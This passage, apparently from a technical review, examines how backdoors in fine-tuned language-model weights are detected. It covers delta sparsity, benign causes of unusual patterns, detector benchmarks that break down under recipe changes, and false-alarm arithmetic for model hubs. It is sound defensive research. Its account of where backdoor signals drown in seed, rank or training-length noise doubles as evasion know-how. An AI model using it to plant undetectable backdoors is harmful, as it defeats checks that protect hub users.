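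The reported share of unchanged entries depends heavily on the cutoff. Mukherjee and colleagues counted an entry as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. In bf16, weights smaller than about 0.002 can change by less than that, so the rule misses real changes. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a test equivalent to checking whether the stored values before and after training are identical. By this test, 36–92% of entries were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

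The table compares cutoffs on the same models. The first two rows combine figures from Wu and colleagues, who used the 0.00001 cutoff, with those from Zhu and colleagues. The other rows come from Mukherjee and colleagues, whose strictest cutoff was 0.00000001.

| Model | Unchanged, cutoff 0.00001 | Unchanged, strict test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | 70.3% | 45.5% |
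| Mistral-7B-Instruct-SimPO | 89.1% | 59.4% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-RL | 68.5% | 68.1% |

Sparsity doesn't reliably identify the training method either. Wu and colleagues list one supervised maths fine-tune with 60% of its entries unchanged and one reinforcement-learning model with 47%.

### Number format, learning rate or something else

Researchers disagree about why so few entries change. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the reason is the training data, because a model needs little adjustment when it trains on text it would have written anyway. Consistent with this, supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91% of entries unchanged, while preference tuning on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Removing two common limits on how far a model can drift made almost no difference. But they compared public models as well as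 their own, and the training recipes differed in more than the data.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, separated the effect of the data from that of the learning rate. They trained small student models to match the word probabilities of larger teacher models, using answers written by either the student or the teacher. At a learning rate of 0.00001, 85–90% of entries stayed unchanged, compared with only 52–60% at 0.00005. Teacher-written answers gave deltas at least as sparse as student-written ones in every matched comparison, the opposite of what the data explanation predicts.

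The number format also has a large effect on how many entries change. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the same reinforcement-learning updates in several formats. Between one synchronisation of the weights and the next, 99.5% of the entries changed in fp32, but only 2.4% in fp16, 0.6% in bf16 and 0.07% in the coarser fp8. Only 5–6% of the matrices and other weight arrays were completely unchanged. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step. However, reinforcement learning became unstable in its runs at learning rates above about 0.000005, and at lower rates most steps are too small to change a weight stored in bf16.

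These changes cover very short stretches of training, and small steps can add up when the trainer keeps an fp32 copy of the weights. The earlier random-walk estimate, η√T, gives a rough prediction for a finished model. The table assumes that the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, that training uses an fp32 working copy, and that the final model is saved in bf16. It also assumes the learning rate in the last row.

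| Recipe | Typical change | Predicted share unchanged | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised: rate 0.00001, 1,000 updates | 0.00032 | 11% | 0.6–18.8% |
| Reinforcement learning: rate 0.000001, 1,200 updates | 0.000035 | 64% | 36–92% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero: rate 0.000001, 8,000 updates | 0.000089 | 35% | 86% |

The first two rows suggest that learning rate and rounding can explain most of the usual gap between the two methods. DeepSeek-R1-Zero doesn't fit this explanation. Its reported share uses the looser cutoff, and its weights may be larger than assumed, but its updates may also have cancelled one another more than random steps would.

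Zhu and colleagues accept that bf16 makes the changes look sparse, and confirmed that raising the learning rate largely removes the effect. But they argue that the base model's structure steers the changes to particular places, and that rounding only makes this visible. They compared one query matrix across five runs with different data and algorithms. For an average pair of runs, 58% of the entries that changed in either run changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. Changes also fell less often on the large weights that matter most to the matrix's strongest directions.

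Rounding alone would produce much of this overlap. All runs from one base model start with the same small weights, and those are the entries where bf16 can record small changes. If the weights have the same bell-shaped distribution and the changes are random and independent, the expected overlap in this case is about 55%. By the same calculation, two of Mukherjee and colleagues' runs with different seeds would share about 63% of their changed entries. Mukherjee and colleagues measured 60.5%, against a chance level of 36.7%. Rounding would also explain why Wu and colleagues found two reinforcement-learning deltas from the same base to be nearly orthogonal, because the runs would change many of the same entries but in unrelated directions.

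Zhu and colleagues' main causal test has the same weakness. They rotated the value and output matrices of chosen layers without changing the model's outputs, and the overlap in those layers fell to chance level. A rotation removes the original structure, but it also changes which entries are small, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

There is better evidence that learning rate and format don't fully explain the difference. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) finds that supervised fine-tuning changes the weights much more than reinforcement learning, even with the same learning rate and amount of data. Its updates may point in more similar directions because it trains toward fixed answers. Other training choices also affect how many weights change. *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs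 through Conservative SFT* (2026) reports that, in robot-control models, limiting how far each update could change the model's behaviour cut the share of changed weights from 30% to 15%.

Low learning rates and bf16 therefore explain most of the sparsity. The training method contributes less, and researchers haven't yet measured its effect cleanly. To a defender, then, a delta with few changed entries is ordinary, particularly if those entries had small base weights. Changes confined to a few large weights would be harder to explain by low learning rates and bf16.

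### Benign causes of odd patterns

If a pattern of weight changes can have a benign cause, the pattern alone is weak evidence of a backdoor. The defender should look for signs of that cause, but finding them doesn't rule out a backdoor, since an attacker can also train a single layer or use a low learning rate.

| Pattern | Benign causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Only one layer or a few layers changed | The developer trained only those layers, or merged them in from another model | Adapter or merge configuration; whether the other layers are identical to the base |
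| Only some attention matrices changed | An adapter covers only those matrices, or a tool such as *TopoTuner* froze the rest | Whether the same matrices changed in most layers |
| Only the output head changed | The developer froze the rest of the model to train a classifier or adjust token scores | The head's shape and the model's stated purpose |
| A few embedding rows changed a lot | New chat markers, reserved tokens, or words from a new language or field | Which tokens the rows belong to |
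| Embeddings and head changed far more than the layers | The developer adapted the vocabulary to a new language | Whether the changed rows match that language |
| Few entries changed, scattered across all layers | Low learning rate, bf16, reinforcement learning, limits on each update, or a random training mask | Whether the changed entries had small base weights |
| Early layers identical to the base | The developer froze them | Whether the unchanged layers form one block |
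| Early layers changed only weakly | An adapter trained on long reasoning problems | Other adapters for the same base and task |
| MLP matrices dominate the delta norm | They have more entries than the attention matrices | Change per entry and relative delta norm |
| Normalisation weights unchanged | bf16 rounding, or an adapter that doesn't cover them | Size of the base weights; adapter configuration |
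| One layer's value and output matrices look replaced | A rotation or reordering that leaves the outputs unchanged | Whether the product of the two matrices, head by head, is still the same |

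## How benign variation has affected detectors in tests

Delta-based detectors have scored nearly perfectly when researchers trained the benign and backdoored models with the same recipe. They have often done worse when the recipe changed, and in one developer's report, a weight-based score flagged every clean adapter from ordinary hub users. Nearly all of this evidence comes from LoRA adapters, but Bulut's reviewer was tested on full fine-tunes and flagged 7 of 320 benign models.

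### Near-perfect scores with matched recipes

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built PADBench, an early large test set of 13,300 benign and backdoored adapters. They trained each adapter on its own random subset of a standard dataset, such as film reviews or news stories. The benign adapters in one group therefore saw different examples but shared a task, base model, rank and adapter method.

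Their detector, also named PEFTGuard, feeds the query and value deltas from every layer into a neural network instead of reducing them to summary measures. For Llama-2-7B, that means more than a billion numbers per adapter. Sun and colleagues trained it on a random 80% of the adapters and tested it on the other 20%. Average accuracy was at least 98% for every attack, adapter method and base model they tried. But a random split only tests the detector on new adapters made with familiar training recipes, so it doesn't measure how often the detector would wrongly flag a benign adapter trained with, for example, an unusual learning rate.

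Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used a more varied benign set of 400 calibration adapters, covering eight datasets that included general instructions, school mathematics and code. However, all the adapters had rank 16, and the detector read only layer 21. Using twenty features, it made no errors on 50 benign and 50 backdoored test adapters for each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma). With only 50 benign test adapters per family, the true false-alarm rate could still be several per cent.

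The first version of their paper, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, covered only Llama. Its detector summed the four attention deltas and computed five features from the result. It was 97% accurate, flagging 48 of 50 backdoored adapters and 1 of 50 benign ones. The abstract gives the false-alarm rate as less than 2%, but 1 in 50 is exactly 2%. The benign test adapters came from four of the eight calibration datasets, so this test didn't include an unfamiliar task either.

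In the later version, the features based on the Frobenius norm were the weakest, with AUCs of 0.57–0.61. The first detector had also learned to give the norm only about 10% of the weight, while kurtosis and the largest singular value's share of the total together received about 80%. One would expect this if the norms of benign adapters differ widely from dataset to dataset.

The first version lists a benign mean and standard deviation for each feature, which would be direct evidence of that variation, but the example adapter listed beside them is mathematically impossible. Its largest singular value is 8.5, which is 92% of the sum of its singular values, so the sum is about 9.2. Its Frobenius norm is given as 12.3, but a Frobenius norm can't exceed that sum. The benign means and standard deviations may be just as unreliable.

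### Which feature works depends on the benign set

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about norms. The adapters were trained to make Qwen2.5-1.5B label prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a model. The main comparison used four clean adapters, which differed only in random seed, and 30 poisoned ones. All had rank 16 and were trained for 200 steps at the same learning rate.

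Lelle measured the size of BA in each of the 196 adapted matrices as

‖BA‖ / √(mn),

where m and n are the matrix's dimensions. This is the root-mean-square entry of BA. The best detection score was the standard deviation of these 196 values, which is high when some matrices change much more than others. It separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000, and the plain average of the 196 values reached 0.983. Measures of how strongly one direction dominates the delta scored only 0.52–0.64.

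Differences between the benign sets can explain much of the disagreement. Lelle's clean adapters learned one task from the same 546 examples, so their norms were nearly equal and a small increase stood out. An increase of that size would not stand out among benign adapters trained on eight different datasets. The concentration measures may have failed for a similar reason, since an adapter that only has to choose between two words could have a concentrated delta without a backdoor.

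Poisoning raised the norms only slightly, by an average of 1.9–2.9% for the MLP matrices and 0.4–1.4% for the attention matrices. The detection score ranged from 0.0001024 to 0.0001052 for the clean adapters and from 0.0001062 to 0.0001119 for the poisoned ones. By these figures, the gap between the groups is about a third of the spread of the clean scores, although Lelle describes it as about ten times that spread.

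An honest developer could easily push a clean adapter's score over the threshold by using a slightly higher learning rate. Early in training, an adapter's norm grows in proportion to the learning rate, so training at 0.00021 instead of 0.0002 should raise all the norms and their standard deviation by about 5%. The average clean score would rise from 0.0001043 to about 0.0001095, well above the threshold of 0.0001052.

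That threshold is the highest of the four clean scores, which guarantees zero false alarms on those four adapters. A fifth clean adapter from the same recipe would still have a one-in-five chance of scoring highest and triggering a false alarm.

The comparison also lacks a control. The poisoned adapters trained on additional examples with a trigger and a wrong label, while the clean ones had none. The score might therefore respond to any new material that conflicts with the rest of the data, rather than to the backdoor specifically. Clean adapters trained on the same additional prompts with correct labels, like the controls Petrowitsch and colleagues used, would help separate the two explanations.

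### When seed noise exceeds the backdoor signal

Lelle repeated the test on the larger Qwen2.5-7B with the same data, rank and number of steps. The AUC of the detection score fell from 1.000 to 0.645. The test had 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters, and the poisoned adapter scored higher in 49 of the 76 clean-poisoned pairs. None of the 19 weight statistics in the study had an AUC above 0.70 on the 7B model.

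The table groups the scores by random seed, with clean and poisoned adapters together.

| Seed | Lowest score (× 10⁻⁵) | Highest score (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.73 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.14 | 6.38 |
| 42 | 6.23 | 6.42 |

Every adapter with seed 1, including the poisoned ones, scored below the clean adapters with seeds 2 and 42. A threshold low enough to catch the poisoned seed-1 adapters would also flag both of those clean adapters.

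At 1.5 billion parameters, poisoning raised the average score by 4.4%, and the clean scores had a standard deviation of 1.1%. At 7 billion, poisoning raised the average by only 0.9%, and the clean standard deviation was 3.4%. The signal-to-noise ratio fell from 4.2 to about 0.26.

The 3.4% spread between seeds doesn't necessarily conflict with the CLIP experiments, in which norms hardly varied between seeds, because the two studies used different measures and training methods. Jang and colleagues measured the size of the delta after full fine-tuning, while Lelle's score measures how unevenly the change is distributed among matrices. Lelle's adapters also started from random values of A and trained for only 200 steps.

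Lelle attributes the noise to those random starting values, but the same seed also controlled the order of the training data and the choice of examples to poison, so the experiment can't show which of the three matters most. The distinction matters little to a defender, because uploaders rarely publish their seeds.

On Llama-3.2-1B a different feature worked best, the average of the norms, which had an AUC of 1.000, compared with 0.556 for their standard deviation. This test had only three clean and three poisoned adapters. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six score highest, so a useless statistic has a 1-in-20 chance of putting all the poisoned ones on top by luck. Lelle tried 19 statistics and four reached 1.000, but three of those were averages of norms and so are closely related.

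Lelle had more success carrying over a threshold for a detector that runs the model. It places about 40 short phrases in front of test prompts, one at a time, and measures how far the most effective phrase stands out from the others. A threshold of 0.025, set on the 1.5B model, correctly classified all the 7B and Llama adapters in the test, though each group contained only one clean adapter. In a later experiment on the 1.5B model, a clean adapter scored 0.031, which is above the threshold.

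### Thresholds that fail at another rank

Lelle also trained three clean and three poisoned adapters at each of ranks 8 and 32. The norm-based score separated the two groups perfectly at both ranks, but the threshold from rank 16 failed at both. It flagged none of the six adapters at rank 8 and all six at rank 32.

The direction of this error depends on whether the score includes the scaling constant α/r. The score uses BA, but the actual weight delta is (α/r)BA. Lelle set α to 16 for the main experiments and reports changing only the rank in this one, so the constant would be 2 at rank 8 and 0.5 at rank 32. The last two columns of the table apply it to the reported scores.

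| Rank | Clean, BA (× 10⁻⁵) | Poisoned, BA (× 10⁻⁵) | Clean, actual delta (× 10⁻⁵) | Poisoned, actual delta (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | 15.5–16.3 | 16.6–17.1 |
| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | 10.2–10.5 | 10.6–11.2 |
| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | 6.3–6.4 | 6.5–6.7 |

If the detector measured the actual delta, the rank-16 threshold would flag every rank-8 adapter and miss every backdoored rank-32 adapter. This fits the earlier calculation that, with α fixed, a higher rank gives a smaller delta. Lelle recommends reading the rank from the adapter's configuration file and using a separate threshold for each rank. By the same reasoning, a detector that measures the actual delta would also need to account for α.

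The AUC doesn't reflect the problem because it doesn't depend on a particular threshold. At rank 32, the AUC was 1.000 even though the old threshold had a false-alarm rate of 100%.

The rank and layer tests by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues have this limitation. In the first version of their paper, they argued that rank 8 was too low for a clear backdoor signal and that at rank 32 the signal blended into benign noise. In the later version, they report a milder effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, separability at layer 21 was 0.61 at rank 8, 0.79 at rank 16 and 0.75 at rank 32. Layer mattered more than rank. At rank 16, separability was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9 and 0.74 at layer 27.

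Each of these scores is the average of four measurements, rescaled so that the lowest value in the experiment becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Only one of the four is the size of the weight change. The others appear to come from the model's internal activations, which the detector doesn't use. The experiment therefore suggests where benign and backdoored adapters differ most, but the scores are not detection rates and don't show how many benign rank-32 adapters a detector calibrated at rank 16 would flag.

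The base model had an even larger effect on the features. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues averaged the five features over all the matrices in each of 2,104 adapters, then compared the adapters in pairs. The average cosine similarity was 0.32 within a model family and −0.15 between families. They conclude that backdoors shift the features within each family, but that backdoored adapters from different families don't form a common cluster. This is another reason to keep a separate benign reference set for each base model.

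### Unseen attacks and adapter types

In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) used the PADBench adapters to test how well detectors transfer. Their detector, also called Z-PEFT, splits the query and value deltas by *attention head*, one of the parallel units that make up an attention block. For each head, it records the eight largest singular values and eight summary measures, including stable rank, effective rank and the norm. This gives about 49,000 features for a Llama-2-7B adapter. A linear classifier combines them into one score.

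Each test below measures how well the detector ranked a kind of adapter that was left out of its training. LoRA+ trains the A and B matrices at different learning rates, and QLoRA stores the frozen base model in 4 bits to save memory.

| Left out of training | AUC |
|---|---|
| One rank, from 8 to 1024 | 0.981–1.000 |
| Rank 2048 | 0.960 |
| LoRA, QLoRA, DoRA or LoRA+ | 0.992–1.000 |
| One of four attacks on a news classifier | 0.910–0.989 |
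| One attack on instruction-following data | 0.635 |
| AdaLoRA | 0.263 |

When AdaLoRA was left out of training, the detector rated the clean adapter as more suspicious than the backdoored one in about 74% of pairs. It ranked AdaLoRA adapters perfectly when its training data included some, so the backdoors were not especially hard to find. Pitzalis and colleagues suggest that this failure occurred because AdaLoRA distributes rank unevenly among matrices. An honest developer's choice of adapter method thus reversed the meaning of the score. Reversing the score would help with AdaLoRA, but a defender would know to do this only after testing the detector on labelled AdaLoRA adapters.

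More variety in the training set didn't always improve detection. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained the detector on other ranks of the same attack, it reached an AUC of 0.9999 on the rank-256 adapters. The AUC was 0.887 when they trained it on a mixture of tasks, attacks and adapter methods that still excluded that attack at rank 256. A single classifier for many recipes has to use features that mean the same thing in all of them, which rules out some features that would be useful for a single recipe.

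None of these tests gives a false-alarm rate that a hub could use. To calculate accuracy, Pitzalis and colleagues counted the backdoored adapters in the test set and flagged that many of the highest-scoring adapters. If 50 of 100 adapters had backdoors, for instance, they flagged the top 50. The number of false alarms therefore equals the number of missed backdoors. A real defender doesn't know how many downloads contain backdoors. The rule would also flag nothing in a set of 50 clean adapters, however high they scored. Pitzalis and colleagues acknowledge that practical use would require a different way to set the threshold.

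Pitzalis and colleagues also retested the two earlier detectors. When trained on one attack against the news classifier and tested on another, PEFTGuard had an average AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.872 for Z-PEFT. PEFTGuard transferred well, but its score was well below its near-perfect results on familiar attacks. When trained on several attacks at once, PEFTGuard averaged 0.840 and Z-PEFT 0.943, but that comparison was less even because they limited PEFTGuard's training to 24 hours, enough for almost three passes through the data.

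The five-feature detector from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had an average AUC of 0.479 on unseen attacks, slightly worse than guessing. It did little better on attacks it had trained on, with AUCs of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.64 for three of them, so unfamiliar attacks can't be the main reason it failed.

The PADBench adapters differ from the original ones in ways that could matter. Their base model is Llama-2-7B, and they contain only query and value deltas, whereas the original detector summed all four attention deltas. Layer 21 was chosen for Llama-3.2-3B and may not be the best layer in Llama-2-7B. Pitzalis and colleagues also tested the five-feature design, not the later twenty-feature one. Their result shows that a detector can be 97% accurate on one collection of adapters and perform at chance on another, but it doesn't measure how well the later detector transfers.

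### Training length as a confounder

A detector can also appear to work because the benign and backdoored models differ in some other way. The developer behind *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, a contest on Hugging Face, found and withdrew one such result. By July 2026, the developer had reported in a Hugging Face discussion that a weight-based score separated clean from backdoored adapters in an unnamed public collection with an AUC of 1.0. However, every clean adapter in the collection had trained for half as long as every backdoored one.

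By the earlier formulas, doubling the number of steps should enlarge a delta by about 41% if the steps point in random directions and by up to 100% if they all point the same way. Poisoning raised the average norms in Lelle's 1.5B adapters by less than 3%. A score sensitive to norms could therefore separate the collection perfectly by training length, even if the backdoors left no measurable trace. It would then flag any honest developer's model that was trained for longer.

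Much smaller differences can have a similar effect. Lelle avoided this problem by fixing training at 200 steps. If the study had instead fixed the number of passes through the data, adding 25 poisoned examples to the original 546 would have increased the number of steps by 4.6%. By the random-walk estimate, that increase alone would make the norms about 2.3% larger, which is as much as poisoning added to the MLP matrices.

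Holding training length constant removes this confounder but doesn't show how the detector handles benign variation in length. Lelle notes that training duration never varied in the study. A better test would train clean and backdoored adapters for 200 and 400 steps, set the threshold on the 200-step clean adapters, and count how many of the 400-step clean adapters the detector flags. The detector is measuring the training recipe if its scores follow training length more closely than the presence of a backdoor.

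### Clean adapters from hub users

With benign reference adapters from a matching recipe, the same developer's weight-based score transferred to an unfamiliar model architecture with a result of 0.854, presumably an AUC. The developer later tested the score on adapters uploaded by hub users, without a matching reference set, and it flagged all 210 clean adapters. The developer concluded that the score couldn't tell a backdoored adapter from a community one.

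This is the most direct evidence about benign variation on a hub, but it is poorly documented. The post links to a public results board, but doesn't itself list the adapters, their base models and ranks, or the threshold. It also doesn't explain how the developer knew that the adapters were clean, although a few wrong labels would hardly change the result. The missing recipes matter more, because the fix depends on what caused the false alarms. If most of the adapters had a different rank from the reference set, a separate threshold for each rank might remove many of them. If learning rates and training lengths were the cause, the problem would be harder to fix, because a defender usually can't look those up.

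The developer had better results with a second method, which tries to recover the hidden output from the weights. It flagged none of 68 clean models in one test and none of 20 community fine-tunes in another, though the 20 came from 14 authors and so are not fully independent. However, it flagged 1 of 18 benign models whose task resembled the hidden behaviour, and it detected only about 40% of the backdoors of the type it was built to find. The results also depend on who judges the recovered text. A second judge mostly agreed with the first but wrongly flagged 1 of 10 clean models.

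Other scanners have rated clean models as more suspicious than backdoored ones. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* offered seven small models, of which one had an undisclosed trigger and five were decoys. According to the developer, every published scanner that could run on a language model missed the backdoor, and a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. One of them, BAIT, scored the unmodified base model above its alarm threshold. Since the developer also designed the backdoor and ran the scanners, this result needs an independent test. Lelle found a similar reversal with STRIP, which checks how stable a model's answer is when the input changes. Its AUC was 0.0 on three clean and three backdoored adapters.

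*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), a much larger study, tested *data-free* detectors, which need no clean sample data, on a benchmark of more than 30,000 models. Existing methods had performed well on laboratory models in earlier studies but failed on most of the pretrained models. This supports testing detectors on realistic models, but it doesn't give a false-alarm rate for delta-based detectors, because data-free detection is a wider category and a failure can be a missed backdoor as well as a false alarm.

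Another problem with real hub models, unlike laboratory models, is that nobody may know whether a flagged model has a backdoor. In a Hugging Face forum thread, a researcher reported that a new scanning algorithm had flagged two text classifiers on the hub, one for toxic comments and one for film reviews. Both misclassified texts that the researcher had produced with repeated phrases and certain sentence structures, while most other models classified the same texts correctly. The researcher inferred that someone had probably planted the behaviour.

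The alarms could have an innocent explanation, because an ordinary classifier can accidentally learn to associate a pattern with a label, and text containing that pattern then works like a trigger. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) calls these accidents natural backdoors and describes a search for them in 40 image models and 14 language models from the internet, all trained normally. The forum post includes no training data or statement from the uploaders that could show whether this explanation is correct. It also doesn't give the number of models scanned, so a false-alarm rate couldn't be calculated even if both alarms were false.

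## Calculating false alarms across a model hub

A detector's usefulness depends on how many backdoored models it catches at a false-alarm rate its users can tolerate. The false-alarm rate alone doesn't measure this, because raising the threshold until the detector flags nothing cuts the rate to zero. No single rate suits every detector, because the best rate depends on how much the scores of benign and backdoored models overlap and on how rare backdoors are.

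### The overlap limit

Statisticians measure overlap with the *total variation distance* (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The scores above a detector's threshold are one such set. Backdoored models fall in it at the true-positive rate, also called *recall*, and benign models fall in it at the false-alarm rate. Therefore

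recall − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(benign scores, backdoored scores).

This limit holds for every threshold. A better score can raise it, but only up to the total variation distance between the distributions of benign and backdoored deltas.

Suppose the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread and averages d standard deviations apart. The total variation distance is then 2Φ(d/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the benign average, so recall is Φ(d − 2.33).

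The first and last rows of the table use the separations Lelle measured on the 1.5B and 7B models. The middle row assumes mixed recipes widen the spread of the 1.5B scores tenfold.

| Separation (standard deviations) | Total variation distance | Recall at 1% false alarms | Recall at 0.1% | Recall at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 0.96 | 97% | 87% | 68% |
| 0.42 | 0.17 | 3% | 0.4% | 0.05% |
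| 0.26 | 0.10 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

A tenfold wider spread is a modest assumption. The clean 1.5B scores varied by only 1.1% because the adapters shared a training recipe. Ten times that is still only 11%, and doubling α alone can double an adapter's norm. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector catches 3% of backdoored models, only slightly more than the 1% that random flagging would catch on average.

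In the 7B results, the best single feature caught 9 of 19 poisoned adapters (47%) without flagging any of the four clean ones. With only four clean adapters to set the threshold, the expected false-alarm rate on new clean adapters is 20%. If the scores followed normal curves with the same AUC as that feature (0.697), recall would be 46% at that rate and only 6% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

### Why most flags would be wrong

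Almost every model on a hub is presumably benign, so even a good detector can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose ten of the 447,457 fine-tunes in the early-2025 census have backdoors. A detector with 95% recall would catch 9.5 of them on average. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it would also flag about 4,475 benign models, and only 0.2% of its flags would be correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce the false alarms to about 45 and raise the share of correct flags to 17.5%.

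Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If a share π of the models have backdoors, the recall is R and the false-alarm rate is F, then

share of flags that are correct = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Half the flags are correct when the false-alarm rate F is about πR, or about 0.002% with ten backdoors. The table shows the share of correct flags at 95% recall.

| Backdoored models among 447,457 | 1% false alarms | 0.1% | 0.01% |
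|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 2.1% | 17.5% |
| 100 | 2.1% | 17.5% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 17.5% | 68% | 96% |

The last column is optimistic because a stricter threshold also lowers recall. With a separation of 4.2 standard deviations, recall at a 0.01% false-alarm rate is 68%. With ten backdoors in the hub, the share of flags that are correct then falls from 17.5% to 13%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the same problem in computer security. Its example is a small network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them from break-ins. That is 2 in 100,000, almost the same share as ten backdoors among 447,457 models. Even if the alarm system caught every break-in, it would need a false-alarm rate of 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 2% would be real. The *base-rate fallacy* is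 judging such an alarm by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson also cites research on operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggests that most people have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

The problem is easy to miss in tests because test collections contain so many backdoored models. Among the models that Bulut's reviewer flagged, 85% had backdoors. With the same recall and false-alarm rate on the hub, the reviewer would flag about 9,800 benign models and eight or nine backdoored ones, or roughly one correct flag in 1,150. In TrojAI, a benchmark from the US intelligence research agency IARPA, almost half the models in each set have backdoors, according to *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025). At that prevalence, 99% of the flags from a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate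 would be correct.

A flag can still be a good reason to examine a model more closely. With 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, a flag raises the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 45,000 to about 1 in 470. If a second detector with the same error rates checks every flagged model, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, about 45 false alarms and nine real backdoors remain. Two detectors that both use the weight delta would probably not be independent, since an unusual training recipe could cause false alarms in both, so a test of the model's behaviour is a better second step.

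Lelle combines a weight score and a behavioural test differently, flagging an adapter if either one exceeds its threshold. That rule catches more backdoors, but if each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, the combined rate can reach 2%.

False alarms are less of a problem for a company that screens 20 downloads than for a hub. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the company can expect one false alarm for every five batches of 20. However, each flag is no more likely to be correct than one on the whole hub, unless the company's downloads are riskier than average.

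### How common backdoored models are

The figure of ten backdoored models is an assumption. As of December 2026, no reliable count of backdoored weights on a public hub appears to exist, and the large scans check for other threats.

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. The attackers had hidden Windows malware behind the model data or tampered with the chat template, which formats each prompt before the model reads it. Neither method requires a backdoor in the weights. All five models were in the GGUF format, and Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories. That is 2.2 malicious models per 100,000 GGUF repositories, which matches the share assumed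 above only by coincidence, since the two figures concern different attacks.

Other scans give very different numbers. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security firm Protect AI examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them, or roughly 1.3% of the models. Most of these warnings may have innocent causes. In 2024, another firm, JFrog, found about 100 uploads that ran hidden code on the user's machine. Most appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users (l33tdawg, 2024, *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*).

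AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites PoisonGPT as an example of tampering with a model's answers. PoisonGPT, which inserted false claims into its output, was also a demonstration, and its makers uploaded it to a public hub. The lack of confirmed attacks may mean that weight backdoors are rare, or that nobody has a detector good enough to find them.

### What a clean test can certify

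If backdoors are this rare, a useful detector needs a false-alarm rate far below what most tests can measure. Many papers don't measure their false-alarm rate. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) notes that almost all defences are evaluated only on backdoored models.

A detector with a true false-alarm rate F has a chance of (1 − F)ⁿ of flagging none of n independent benign models. The 95% upper limit is the value of F that makes this chance 5%:

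F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The table applies the formula to tests with no false alarms.

| Benign models tested | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | False alarms on the hub at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 176,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 26,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 4,475 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 447 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 45 |

The second row gives the size of each test by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. The first applies to Khilar's experiment on a mismatch between recipes, in which the original statistic flagged 2 of 6 clean models. After Khilar rescaled each delta to the median norm of the clean reference models, the statistic flagged none of them and still detected every backdoor. Rescaling is a sensible way to remove variation in norm, but six models are too few to show that it solves the problem.

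Even Bulut's test on 320 benign models leaves a lot of uncertainty. Its false-alarm rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9–4.5%, which means between 4,000 and 20,000 false alarms across the hub.

These limits assume that the test models are independent and come from the population the detector will screen. Models that share an author or recipe aren't independent. If a developer makes 30 fine-tunes with one script, their norms and ranks will be similar, so a detector may flag all of them or none. In that extreme case, 300 clean models from ten such developers are only as informative as ten independent models, and a test with no false alarms would give an upper limit of 26% instead of 1%.

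A standard formula covers the cases in between:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of models per group and ρ is the correlation between false alarms within a group. The 50 test adapters for each family in the work of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues came from four datasets, with 12 or 13 adapters each. If ρ were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, they would count as about seven independent models, and the upper limit would rise from 5.8% to about 33%. Adding more adapters from the same recipe would not help much.

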